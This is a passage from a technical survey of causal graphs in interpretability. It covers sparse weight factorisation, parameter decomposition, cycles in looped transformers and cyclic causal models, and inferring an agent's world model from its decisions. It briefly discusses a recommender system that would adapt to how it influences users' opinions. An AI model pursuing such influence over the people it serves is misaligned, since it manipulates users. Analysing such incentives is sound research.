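Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The results favour sparse training, though most nonzero weights failed the test even in the sparse models. The test may be too hard for some weights, since the rules mostly depend on one to three neighbouring tokens and none represented a state such as being inside a string.

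Studying a neuron's incoming weights can reveal more than studying the neuron itself. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers in general, but some of its nine incoming weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. However, a rule that identifies the inputs on which a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight contributes to the computation.

### Sparse factors of an existing model

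*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a dense model that is already trained. It approximates each weight matrix $W$ by a product of two sparse matrices, $W\approx AB$, which inserts a row of new nodes between the matrix's inputs and outputs. This can greatly reduce the number of edges. If 100 inputs all affect 100 outputs equally, the original matrix has 10,000 edges, but one new node can replace them with 100 edges in and 100 out.

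The factors are chosen to reproduce the matrix's outputs on a small sample of text. When the researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero values reduced it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 for a model they had trained with sparse weights from the start. The factored model used less than 1% as much text as that model.

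Both models in that comparison had about 32% as many nonzero weights as the dense matrices, compared with about 0.1% in the sparsest OpenAI models, so it doesn't cover the extreme sparsity that made OpenAI's circuits so small. The final graph also describes a modified GPT-2, because the factors were retrained. In larger models, Yan and colleagues have replaced only parts, such as a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B. Their circuits there needed fewer edges than the alternatives.

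### Splitting the weights without changing the model

Researchers at Goodfire and their collaborators developed a method that leaves the trained model as it is. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta.$$

Each subcomponent $u_cv_c^{\top}$ reads one direction in the activations and writes another. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. The subcomponents are nodes in attribution graphs. A single subcomponent can span several attention heads, and a graph with heads as nodes would have to split it up.

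A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and trains the decomposition so that the model's predictions barely change. A subcomponent with $g_c=0$ can therefore be anywhere from absent to fully present. Some values of $m_c$ are random, and others are chosen adversarially to change the predictions as much as possible.

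This addresses the weakness that Drori found in pruning. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so ordinary pruning could discard them. The adversary would change the score by removing only one, so the method has to mark both as important.

When this method was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token. Running the model with only those raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had originally reached after about 12% of its training. The selected subcomponents therefore miss much of what the model learned.

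The decomposition also failed against a persistent adversary. After the adversary had searched for a damaging combination for 20 steps, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3, compared with about 67 when every weight matrix is deleted. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance isn't desirable, because an adversary can also break a faithful decomposition by exploiting noise. But they can't yet say how much resistance is enough, so it's unclear whether the parts their method marks as unimportant are in fact unimportant.

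## When a graph with cycles is the right description

A language model should complete the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". Ameisen and colleagues traced this answer with a separate transcoder for each layer. They found that Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, starting a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. The graph of these features is acyclic, but drawing one node for each concept creates a cycle between Copenhagen and Denmark.

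The cross-layer transcoder replaces a path of length seven, made up only of Copenhagen features, with features in layer 1, so its graph no longer shows the exchange with the Denmark features. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this graph is unfaithful to the original model if the exchange does occur there. One could test whether it occurs by suppressing the Denmark features in one layer of the original model and measuring whether the Copenhagen features in later layers weaken.

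### How grouping creates loops

If we ignore arrows within groups, grouping the nodes of a DAG gives another DAG exactly when we can order the groups so that every arrow between groups goes from an earlier group to a later one. Grouping only nodes from the same layer always meets this condition, but a group like "Copenhagen" usually spans several layers.

Checking that no path leaves a group and comes back doesn't guarantee that the grouped graph is acyclic. For example, a graph with the arrows $1\to2$ and $3\to4$ has only two paths, each one arrow long. If group $P$ contains nodes 1 and 4 and group $Q$ contains nodes 2 and 3, neither path returns to the group it started from, but the arrows become $P\to Q$ and $Q\to P$, which form a cycle. Grouping a language model's features by topic could have the same result if an early Copenhagen feature activates a Denmark feature at one word, while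 an unrelated Denmark feature activates a late Copenhagen feature at another.

A loop between groups can therefore come from real feedback or just from the grouping. The grouped graph looks the same either way, but adding up its paths can give badly wrong answers. Suppose all arrows have the same weight. We raise the first node by one unit and add up the changes in the other group, first in the original graph and then by following the loop forever:

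| Original graph | Weight 0.5: true effect | Weight 0.5: loop | Weight 0.9: true effect | Weight 0.9: loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate arrows, as above | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 4.74 |
| Chain: Copenhagen → Denmark → Copenhagen → Denmark | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.63 | 4.74 |

The loop approximates the chain well when the arrows are weak, because little influence is left after the first round. When the arrows are strong, the loop includes influence from many rounds that a network with a limited number of layers never performs.

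A researcher who wants an acyclic graph can split the groups into "early Copenhagen" and "late Copenhagen", which keeps the order of events but adds nodes. Merging the two concepts into a single node also removes the cycle and keeps the graph small, but it hides which concept had which effect.

### A chatbot that reads its own output

Some models also repeat their computation, so even a graph of their components has a loop if it shows each component only once. A chatbot, for example, runs its whole network again for every token it writes, and each new token becomes part of the next input. Unrolling the graph, which means drawing a separate copy of the network for each token, turns the loop into a chain. The result is an exact DAG because the model never changes a token it has already written.

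If the model samples its tokens, each choice also has its own noise. The unrolled graph therefore fits the usual definition of a structural causal model better than a graph of the activations within one pass does.

The main drawback is the graph's size. It needs 156,000 component nodes for a 1,000-token reply from the 12-layer transformer in the first section. An intervention can also change the number of nodes, because the length of the reply depends on what the model writes.

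Researchers who intervene partway through a reply have to decide whether to keep the rest of the text fixed. Suppose they suppress a feature for uncertainty at the tenth token. If they then feed in the original text, they measure only the effect that reaches later tokens through attention. If they let the model continue by itself, the eleventh token may change, and so may every token after it. The second experiment includes the arrows from each output to the next input, which the first one cuts.

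Unrolling also makes a recurring pattern harder to see. If expressing doubt makes a model more likely to express doubt again, the unrolled graph contains hundreds of similar arrows. One node with an arrow to itself would be easier to read, as long as the arrow has a label such as "at a later token".

### Looped transformers that work step by step

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces each token. If $x^{(t)}$ is its state after round $t$, then

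$$x^{(t)}=f\big(x^{(t-1)}+\tau_t\big),$$

where $f$ is the block and $\tau_t$ is a learned vector that marks the round. Some designs leave out $\tau_t$. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, call each execution of a layer a virtual layer, so two layers repeated eight times make 16 virtual layers. With one node for each, the graph is a DAG again, and activation patching works as it does in an ordinary transformer.

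Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, tested whether the rounds correspond to steps a person can understand. They gave small transformers a shuffled list of arrows that join 16 numbered nodes in a ring. Each model had to start at a given node, follow the arrows for a set number of hops, and report the final node. The researchers knew each intermediate node, so they could check when it became readable from the model's state, even though the models weren't trained to report it.

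A model with four layers repeated for eight rounds made about one hop per round. On an eight-hop problem, it took about two rounds to make the first hop and later caught up by making two hops in one round. A model with four rounds made several hops in each. A model with two layers and 16 rounds finished an eight-hop problem by round 12 in two of three training runs.

To test whether the model uses these intermediate nodes, Sesodia and colleagues ran it on two problems with the same ring but different starting nodes. After a given round, they copied the state at the positions where the model writes its answer from one run into the other, then let the remaining rounds finish. In two of three training runs, copying the state after round two or later always made the model give the answer to the problem the state came from. In the third, this was true only from round six onward. The state between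 rounds is therefore a sensible node in a causal graph.

A graph with one variable for the current node in each round is still too simple. If the state contained only that variable, copying the state into a problem with a different ring would make the model follow the new ring's arrows from the copied node. This happened in only one of five training runs. In the others, the state probably contains more than the current node.

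Unrolling also loses the fact that every round uses the same weights. An ordinary 32-layer transformer has the same layer graph as four layers repeated eight times, but it solved the task differently. Sesodia and colleagues show an example at the learning rate where the ordinary transformer succeeded in four of five runs. None of the intermediate nodes were readable in the first 25 layers, and all of them became readable between layers 26 and 30. A reader of the unrolled graph should know which copies share weights, because editing a shared weight changes all of those copies, while patching an activation changes only one.

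A loop that works through a series of different values needs a graph with a separate node for each step. If the shared rule is drawn instead as a single node with an arrow to itself, it becomes $z := \pi(z)$, where $\pi$ gives the next node in the ring. This works as an instruction to repeat, but as an equation it has no solution, because no node in a ring of 16 is its own successor.

### Looped transformers that settle

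Other looped models keep refining the same state until it barely changes. Blayney and colleagues ran four looped language models on 256 school mathematics problems and compared the state after each round with the state after 128 rounds. The state settled quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model, but it kept drifting in Ouro.

The layers within the block don't all settle on the same state. If the block has $k$ layers $B_1,\ldots,B_k$, the settled states satisfy

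$$h_1=B_1(h_k,e),\qquad h_2=B_2(h_1),\qquad\ldots,\qquad h_k=B_k(h_{k-1}),$$

where $e$ is the prompt. Each layer has its own constant state, and the model cycles through these states in every round. Attention patterns become constant too. Once this has happened, further copies in an unrolled graph are near-duplicates, and a ring of $k$ nodes describes the model more compactly.

These equations must include the prompt. If the prompt entered only at the start, and the block led to the same settled state from any starting point, that state would not depend on the prompt. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, consider the key difference among the eight looped models they inspected to be whether the prompt enters again in every round. It does in Huginn and Parcae, so their unrolled graphs have arrows from the prompt to every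 copy of the block. Ouro's graph has arrows from the prompt only to the first copy, so its state must carry the prompt's information from round to round.

Blayney and colleagues partly explain the stability with a simplified model, in which the next state is $Ax_t+Be$ plus a nonlinear part. Without the nonlinear part, the state settles only if the spectral radius of $A$, its largest absolute eigenvalue, is below 1. The converted Llama has a spectral radius of 0.48, and two other converted models have 0.45 and 0.52. These values suggest that the full models settle, but can't prove it, because the calculation omits the nonlinear part. The calculation also doesn't strictly apply to Huginn or Ouro, which rescale the state in a way the formula leaves out.

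Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which researchers trained small Parcae models with a single number, $\rho$, in place of $A$. Training used at most 16 rounds. With $\rho=0.25$, the models still predicted text about equally well when they ran for more rounds than in training. With $\rho=1$, their states kept growing and their predictions got worse. A graph of the trained rounds would therefore be a poor guide to what the models with $\rho=1$ do when run for more rounds.

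A model can use a loop to settle on an answer or to work step by step, and this difference may help explain a conflict in the evidence. Lu and colleagues (2025) found little sign that Huginn takes one reasoning step per round. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that Lu and colleagues' method for reading the state was too weak, and that Huginn's training, which varies the number of rounds, may discourage a fixed schedule of steps. Blayney and colleagues found that Huginn's internal states became more useful for answering science questions over about the first ten rounds, after which the improvement levelled off. This looks more like gradual refinement than like computing a series of intermediate answers.

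Even a settled model can have a strong internal order. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) describes looped models with four-layer blocks in which attention's contribution to the state follows a repeating four-layer pattern. Swapping a single layer hurt a fully looped model considerably more than the other models in the comparison. A ring with one node per layer keeps this order, which merging the block into one node would hide.

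### Models that solve for the settled state

Deep equilibrium models, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2019, make settling part of the definition. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) lists them among the forerunners of today's looped models. For an input $e$, such a model looks for a state that satisfies

$$z^*=f(z^*,e).$$

A deep equilibrium model can find its settled state $z^*$ by applying its layer $f$ repeatedly or by using a faster equation solver. We can unroll the solver's steps into a DAG, but that graph describes the solver, and a different solver would take different steps to the same $z^*$ and the same answer. To see how parts of the settled state depend on each other, we need a graph of the equation being solved, which usually has cycles.

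### Two variables that cause each other

The simplest causal model of this kind has two variables:

$$x=0.5y+e_1,\qquad y=0.5x+e_2.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $x=0.25x+e_1+0.5e_2$, and therefore

$$x=\frac{e_1+0.5e_2}{1-0.25},\qquad y=\frac{0.5e_1+e_2}{1-0.25}.$$

The factor $1/(1-0.25)=1.33$ comes from the loop. Adding one unit to $e_1$ raises $x$ by 1 directly. A quarter of that increase comes back through $y$, then a quarter of that quarter, and so on, for a total of $1+0.25+0.0625+\cdots=1.33$.

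If the two weights are $a$ and $b$ instead, the denominator is $1-ab$, and there is exactly one solution unless $ab=1$. For any number of variables, the linear model $x=W^{T}x+e$ has exactly one solution when the matrix $I-W^{T}$ has an inverse. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) shows that there can be many solutions or none when the matrix has no inverse, as with the true-or-false loops described earlier.

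Even if the equations have exactly one solution, applying them repeatedly may not reach it. With $a=b=2$, $e_1=1$ and $e_2=0$, the only solution is $x=-\tfrac13$ and $y=-\tfrac23$, but if we start anywhere else and keep applying the two rules, the numbers grow without limit. A looped network that computes its state by repetition needs the stronger condition from the last section, which in the linear case is that the spectral radius of $W$ must be below 1. For two variables, this means $ab$ must be between −1 and 1.

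An intervention replaces a variable's equation, just as in an acyclic model. Under $do(y=1)$, the second equation disappears and $x=0.5+e_1$. The loop is cut, because $x$ can no longer affect $y$. With $e_1=1$ and $e_2=0$, several experiments that sound alike have different results:

| Experiment | Where $x$ settles | Where $y$ settles |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system alone | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Hold $y$ at 1, which is $do(y=1)$ | 1.50 | 1 |
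| Set $y$ to 1 once, then let it change | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Add 1 to $y$ in every round | 2 | 2 |

Interpretability researchers use versions of all three interventions. Holding an activation fixed in every round of a looped model corresponds to the $do$ operation in the cyclic graph. Patching it in one round intervenes on one node of the unrolled graph, and in a model that settles, the effect can fade before the model answers. A researcher who patches an early round and sees no change could wrongly conclude that the activation doesn't matter. Steering adds a vector to the activation in every round but leaves the loop intact, so feedback can amplify the effect.

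### When an intervention breaks the model

In an acyclic model, every intervention leaves exactly one solution. A cyclic model can have one solution at first and lose it when someone intervenes. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give this example:

$$x_1=x_2+e_1,\qquad x_2=x_1+x_3+e_2,\qquad x_3=-x_1+e_3.$$

The first two variables increase each other, and $x_3$ dampens the increase. Solving the equations gives $x_1=e_1+e_2+e_3$. If we set $x_3$ to 1, it stops responding, and the first two equations require $e_1+e_2=-1$. This practically never happens with ordinary continuous noise, so the model makes no prediction for the experiment. Setting $x_2$ to 1 as well cuts the remaining loop and restores a solution.

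Bongers and colleagues therefore call a model simple if every subset of its equations has exactly one solution for that subset's variables, given the others. Every acyclic model is simple, and so is the two-variable model whenever $ab\neq1$. In a simple model, every intervention has a definite result, and an arrow has its usual causal meaning. If a model is not simple, intervening on one variable can even change another that no path connects it to.

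Some habits from acyclic graphs fail even in simple models. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent noise, and two other variables form a loop:

$$x_3=x_1x_4+e_3,\qquad x_4=x_2x_3+e_4.$$

$x_1$ and $x_2$ are dependent given $x_3$ and $x_4$, because the probability density contains the factor $|1-x_1x_2|$, which comes from solving the loop. The usual rule for reading independence from a graph wrongly implies that they are independent, but a stricter rule, σ-separation, does not. Bongers and colleagues report that several algorithms for acyclic graphs also work for simple cyclic models if they use σ-separation.

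They also describe a way to remove cycles by replacing each loop with its solution. In the two-variable example, $x$ and $y$ then depend only on $e_1$ and $e_2$, with no arrow between them. The acyclic version gives exactly the same distribution of data, but it wrongly implies that holding $y$ at 1 does nothing to $x$, so a perfect fit to recorded data is no reason to prefer it.

### Learning a cyclic graph from interventions

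Observations alone can't recover the two-variable loop. If the noise is Gaussian, the data give only three useful numbers (the variance of $x$, the variance of $y$ and their covariance), but the model has four unknowns (the two weights and the two noise variances).

A method that allows only acyclic graphs will return one even when the system has a cycle. If both noise variances are 1, then $x$ has variance 2.22 and its covariance with $y$ is 1.78, so a fitted arrow $x\to y$ has weight $1.78/2.22=0.8$. This graph predicts that raising $x$ by one unit will raise $y$ by 0.8, but holding $x$ one unit higher actually raises $y$ by 0.5. It also wrongly predicts that changing $y$ won't affect $x$, and more data won't correct either mistake.

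Interventions solve the problem. If we set $x$ to random values and measure $y$, the slope is 0.5. Setting $y$ randomly and measuring $x$ gives the other weight. Hyttinen and colleagues (2012) generalised this idea in LLC, an algorithm for linear models with cycles. According to *NODAGS-Flow* (Sethuraman, Lopez and colleagues, 2023), LLC can recover the graph if, for every ordered pair of variables, some experiment sets the first and leaves the second free (the "pair condition"). With more than two variables, the measured effects include those that travel through other free variables, so LLC combines the experiments in a system of linear equations to find the direct effects.

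LLC treats each data point as the steady state of a process that repeats with its noise held fixed. Sethuraman and colleagues do the same in NODAGS-Flow, but replace the weighted sums with a neural network, $x=f(x)+\varepsilon$. Instead of forbidding cycles, they require $f$ to be contractive, which means that it always brings two points closer together:

$$\|f(u)-f(v)\|\le L\,\|u-v\|,\qquad L<1.$$

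Repeating the rule then leads to a single solution from any starting point, and the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as $L^k$ after $k$ rounds. Holding some variables fixed preserves this property, so every experiment has exactly one result. The program enforces the property by rescaling the weights in each layer of the neural network.

The method adjusts $f$ to make the observed data as likely as possible. The likelihood contains a correction for feedback:

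$$\log\left|\det(I-J)\right|=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\mathrm{tr}(J^k)}{k},$$

where $J$ contains the slopes of $f$ at the data point. This is nearly the same sum of closed walks that DAGMA pushes to zero to get rid of loops. NODAGS-Flow instead uses it to account for their effect on the data.

Requiring a contraction is stricter than requiring a unique solution, and it can rule out even acyclic graphs. For example, a single arrow $x\to y$ with weight 2 isn't a contraction because it can move points further apart. Sethuraman and colleagues prove that changing the units of the variables fixes this for every DAG. If we measure $y$ in units four times as large, the weight becomes 0.5. Changing units doesn't help with a two-variable loop with both weights equal to 2, because the product of the weights stays at 4.

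In the NODAGS-Flow paper's tests on synthetic nonlinear data, the method did better than its competitors, even when the true graph was acyclic. It assumes that the researcher knows which variables each experiment changed, and that no hidden variable affects several of the measured ones. The first assumption is easy to meet in a neural network, where interventions take little effort. The second is as doubtful here as it was for NOTEARS and DAGMA. An ordinary transformer also never reaches a steady state, since it stops after its last layer. If NODAGS-Flow fitted a loop to the Copenhagen and Denmark features, that loop could therefore have the same problem as the 0.9 column in the earlier table.

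### Choosing between the two kinds of graph

Yin and colleagues argue that cycles are unsuitable for explaining how the parts of a language model pass on and combine information. They are right about the components of a single forward pass, where the architecture already sets an order and a cycle would be an error. An acyclic graph of these components lets a person read from input to output, gives every intervention one result, and ensures that the sum over all paths has finitely many terms.

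Sethuraman and colleagues argue against requiring a DAG for systems like gene regulation, where feedback is common. They accept that the requirement helps when data are scarce, because it narrows the choice of graphs, but think it is less necessary when there are many interventions. Bongers and colleagues point out that the underlying processes are still acyclic over time, and that cycles appear when we describe their equilibrium. So cyclic and acyclic graphs mostly describe different things, and a researcher may need both for the same model.

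An acyclic graph is the right choice when each node belongs to a particular layer, token or round, and the number of rounds is known. Only an acyclic graph is suitable for questions about when something happens or what a one-time patch does, and for loops that pass through a series of different values. If concepts that span several layers create a cycle, the researcher can split them until the graph has no cycles.

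A cyclic graph suits a system that settles into a stable state before anyone measures its output, as long as each intervention holds a variable fixed and leaves exactly one stable solution. Learning such a graph also requires enough interventions to test both directions of each possible loop. Without them, a researcher who suspects feedback should leave the arrow's direction undetermined rather than use an acyclicity constraint to settle it.

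For the Copenhagen prompt, this means tracing the answer in the layer-by-layer graph. A loop between the two concepts is a fair summary if suppressing each one weakens later features for the other, but it isn't suitable for calculating the size of an effect.

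## Recovering the causal graph an agent acts on

A chatbot's advice about bleach and ammonia can imply a causal graph of the outside world, and one can look for that graph without examining the network's internals. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain conditions, if an agent keeps choosing well however someone alters its environment, its choices reveal the causal graph of everything that affects its reward.

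### The theorem and its assumptions

The environment is a DAG of variables, and each variable's probabilities depend on its parents. Two more nodes stand for the agent's decision $D$ and its utility $U$, whose average the agent tries to maximize. An experimenter alters the environment with *local interventions*, which fix a variable or change its value by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as "add 2". The experimenter can also mix interventions by choosing one at random with known probabilities. The agent learns which alteration applies but gets no practice in the altered environment.

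The theorem states that, for almost all environments, the best decisions under every mixture of local interventions determine the DAG and joint distribution over all ancestors of $U$, the variables with a path to it.

One assumption is that the decision affects $U$ directly but does not affect the other variables that influence $U$. This holds for a doctor making a diagnosis but not for a robot that moves objects. Another is that no single policy is best for every distribution of the variables, since an agent with such a policy could ignore the environment. A third is that the variables include all common causes, although the agent need not observe them all.

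"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases. Suppose $X$ controls only how widely $Y$ varies around zero, and the reward is $D+Y$. Changing $X$ never changes the average reward, so the agent's decisions cannot reveal that $X$ affects $Y$.

### Finding a probability from a change of decision

Suppose a warehouse's records show that its basement often floods on nights when the pump is off. Either a stopped pump causes floods, or floods knock out the pump. Every evening, a robot decides whether to move the stock upstairs. Moving it gains 4 if the basement floods and loses 1 if it doesn't. We know these payoffs and can tell the robot about any change we make, but we observe only its decision.

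Let $p$ be the probability of a flood when we switch the pump off ourselves. Moving the stock then gains $4p-(1-p)=5p-1$ on average. If the robot moves it, we learn only that $p$ is at least 0.2.

A mixture of interventions gives the exact value. With probability $q$ we only switch off the pump, and otherwise we also seal the basement so that it can't flood. The average gain from moving the stock is now

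$$q(5p-1)-(1-q)=5pq-1.$$

The robot should leave the stock where it is when $q$ is small and move it when $q$ is above $q^*=1/(5p)$. We try many values of $q$, find where the decision switches, and solve for $p=1/(5q^*)$. Then we do the same with the pump held on:

| Pump | Switch point if a stopped pump causes floods | Flood probability | Switch point if floods stop the pump | Flood probability |
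|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held off | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Held on | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Different switch points show that the pump affects flooding. If the switch points are the same, the pump doesn't affect flooding, but we can't yet conclude that flooding affects the pump, because the pump isn't an ancestor of the reward and so the theorem doesn't cover it. To test for an arrow from flood to pump, we would need a reward that depends on the pump.

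The full proof works backwards from the reward. For each variable, it fixes all the others and identifies the parents as those whose values change the variable's probabilities. To measure a variable several arrows away from the reward, it uses the probabilities already found for the variables in between.

### Agents that make mistakes

Near the switch point, both decisions are almost equally good, so an imperfect robot may switch slightly too early or too late. Its regret is how much average reward it loses compared with the best decision. If the regret is never more than 0.1 and the robot switches at $q=0.25$, we know only that $5p\times0.25$ is within 0.1 of 1, so $p$ is between 0.72 and 0.88. If it switches at $q=0.5$, $p$ is between 0.36 and 0.44. These ranges don't overlap, so the arrow from pump to flood must be real.

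Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones. Conversely, they prove that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out decisions with low regret.

They tested the method on 1,000 random environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables joined by one arrow. The simulated agents chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. Even when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in average reward between the two decisions, the method found the right graph about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports the mathematics, but the experiment didn't include trained networks or graphs with more than two hidden variables.

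The theorem also implies that when the training data can't determine which way an arrow in the causal graph points, no training method can guarantee an agent that copes with every local intervention, because one could infer the arrow's direction from such an agent's decisions.

### Agents that pursue goals over many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) covers agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment's dynamics stay fixed and the goals vary. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent sees the full state of the environment, which has finitely many states, each reachable from every other. For every goal, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent.

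The theorem recovers the probability $P$ that taking a given action in one state leads to another. The estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P=0.5$ and goals with 51 subgoals, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent and at most 0.2 for an agent that succeeds only a quarter as often. So an agent that often fails can still reveal a lot about its environment if its goals are long enough.

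The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches from one option to another. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. We give the agent the goal of pressing the button ten times and having the door open either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The agent has to commit to one of these options, and its actions show which. If the true probability is 0.7, "at most 6" succeeds 35% of the time and "at most 7" succeeds 62% of the time. As we increase $r$, a good agent therefore switches from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$" at $r=7$, and we can infer that the probability is about 0.7.

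Agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Such an agent only needs to identify the best action, and Richens and colleagues prove that its policy puts no useful limits on the probabilities.

Their experiment used an environment with 20 states and five actions. As the agents learned to pursue longer goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The error fell even though every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely on some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

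These probabilities do not determine a full causal graph. If pump and flood are two parts of the same state, an arrow in either direction between them could produce the same probability for each combination on the next evening. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to altered environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

Neither theorem can show that the world is acyclic. Richens and Everitt assume a DAG. In the 2025 paper, the environment can return to an earlier state, but each arrow leads from one time step to the next, as in an unrolled graph.

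### Where the graph is, and whose graph it is

In both theorems, a policy contains a model in the sense that someone who knows the whole policy can calculate the model from it. Neither theorem shows that any part of the network stores the model. A huge table listing the best decision for every possible alteration would satisfy Richens and Everitt's theorem without having a node for the pump. Richens and colleagues also point out that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

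Finding where a network represents its model still requires intervening inside the network. Richens and Everitt cite Li and colleagues (2022), who trained a small GPT on moves in the board game Othello. When they edited the activations that represented the board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. The behavioural method can't locate a model this way, but it doesn't need access to activations. It also avoids the problem, described in the section on causal abstraction, that a flexible map could itself supply the structure attributed to the network.

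The method recovers the true graph of the environment only because we assume that the agent performs well. This is inconvenient for safety work, where the agent's mistakes matter most. If the warehouse robot wrongly believed that the pump has no effect, its switch points would be equal, and we would recover its belief instead of the facts. Richens and colleagues show that their theorem still holds if the agent does well by the standards of its own model, and that the method then recovers that model. But we can't always tell from behaviour alone whether a bad decision came from a false belief or from poor planning.

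### Recognising an agent by how it adapts

These theorems assume we already know which variable is the agent's decision and what its goal is. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) uses experiments to identify both. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

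The main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. Its decision to go left or right ($D$) affects its position ($X$), which affects whether it gets cheese ($U$). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse decides to go right, it therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$.

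The graph $D\to X\to U$ doesn't show why the mouse goes right. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a *mechanism node* for each variable, which sets how that variable depends on its parents. $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule, $\tilde X$ is how slippery the ice is, and $\tilde U$ is how often the cheese is on each side. The mouse can't adapt if someone moves the cheese once, but if someone changes $\tilde U$ so that the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse can learn this over many trials and start going left. This gives an arrow $\tilde U\to\tilde D$, from the mechanism of a consequence to the mechanism of the decision.

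The procedure for finding decisions and goals has four steps:

1. For each pair of nodes, hold all the others fixed and vary the first. Draw an arrow if the second changes.
2. For each arrow $\tilde W\to\tilde V$ between mechanisms, stop $W$ from affecting anything else, and check that $\tilde V$ can still respond to $\tilde W$.
3. Stop $V$ from affecting anything else, and check that the response disappears.
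4. If both checks succeed, label $V$ a decision and $W$ a goal.

The cheese passes both checks. The mouse's position fails the first, because the mouse stops caring about the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. Its position is therefore only a means of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure is correct under strong assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change, break ties consistently, and have a goal that its decisions can affect. The experimenter must also be able to set any mechanism to any rule, which is realistic in a simulation but rarely elsewhere.

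By this definition, a trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, although the policy together with its training process is. Likewise, a thermostat counts only if we include its designers, who would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. Language models are harder to classify because their weights are frozen but they can adapt to a change described in the prompt, as the agents in Richens and Everitt's theorem do.

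Mechanism nodes can also expose a mistake in a safety argument. Everitt and colleagues (2021) proposed a recommender system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, and concluded that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But if the user model is learned from past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the model and therefore the system's policy, so the system would be adapting to how it influences people. The original graph is the same however the user model was built, so the mechanism nodes are needed to show this dependence.

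### Cycles among decision rules

Kenton and colleagues require the ordinary variables to form a DAG but allow cycles among the mechanism nodes. A single mouse creates no cycle because the ice doesn't respond to it, but two agents can create one by adapting to each other. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) gives an example in which each player's decision rule has an arrow to the other's. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) calls the graph of the mechanism nodes alone a relevance graph.

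An arrow from one rule to another means that the second agent would choose a different rule if the first agent's rule changed, so a cycle of these arrows doesn't mean that two actions cause each other at the same moment. A solution is a set of rules in which each is a best response to the others, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

The true-or-false loops from the section on causal abstraction correspond to simple games. Two robots meeting in a corridor can pass only if both keep left or both keep right, so each copies the other ($A:=B$, $B:=A$), and there are two solutions. A goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker chooses, while the kicker wants to shoot to the opposite side ($A:=B$, $B:=\text{not }A$). No fixed pair of choices solves this game, but it is solved if both players choose sides at random with equal probability.

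Kenton and colleagues relate the number of solutions of a cyclic model to the equilibria of a game, but their formal definitions assume exactly one solution under every intervention, so they do not cover the corridor robots. One can still discover both arrows, because each test holds all the other mechanisms fixed, which cuts the loop. Predicting what the robots will do after a change is harder, because it requires knowing which equilibrium they will reach.

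If the agents learn over repeated rounds, the unrolled graph has no cycle, because each agent responds to what the other did earlier. Kenton and colleagues show how to merge a single learner's rounds into one graph, and merging two learners' rounds in the same way can create a cycle. Kenton and colleagues measure mechanisms after learning has settled. If the goalkeeper and the kicker each respond only to the other's last choice, their choices never settle, and the unrolled graph describes them better.

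The graph should allow cycles here. Deleting one arrow between the corridor robots would make it represent a different game, in which one robot sets its rule without regard to the other.

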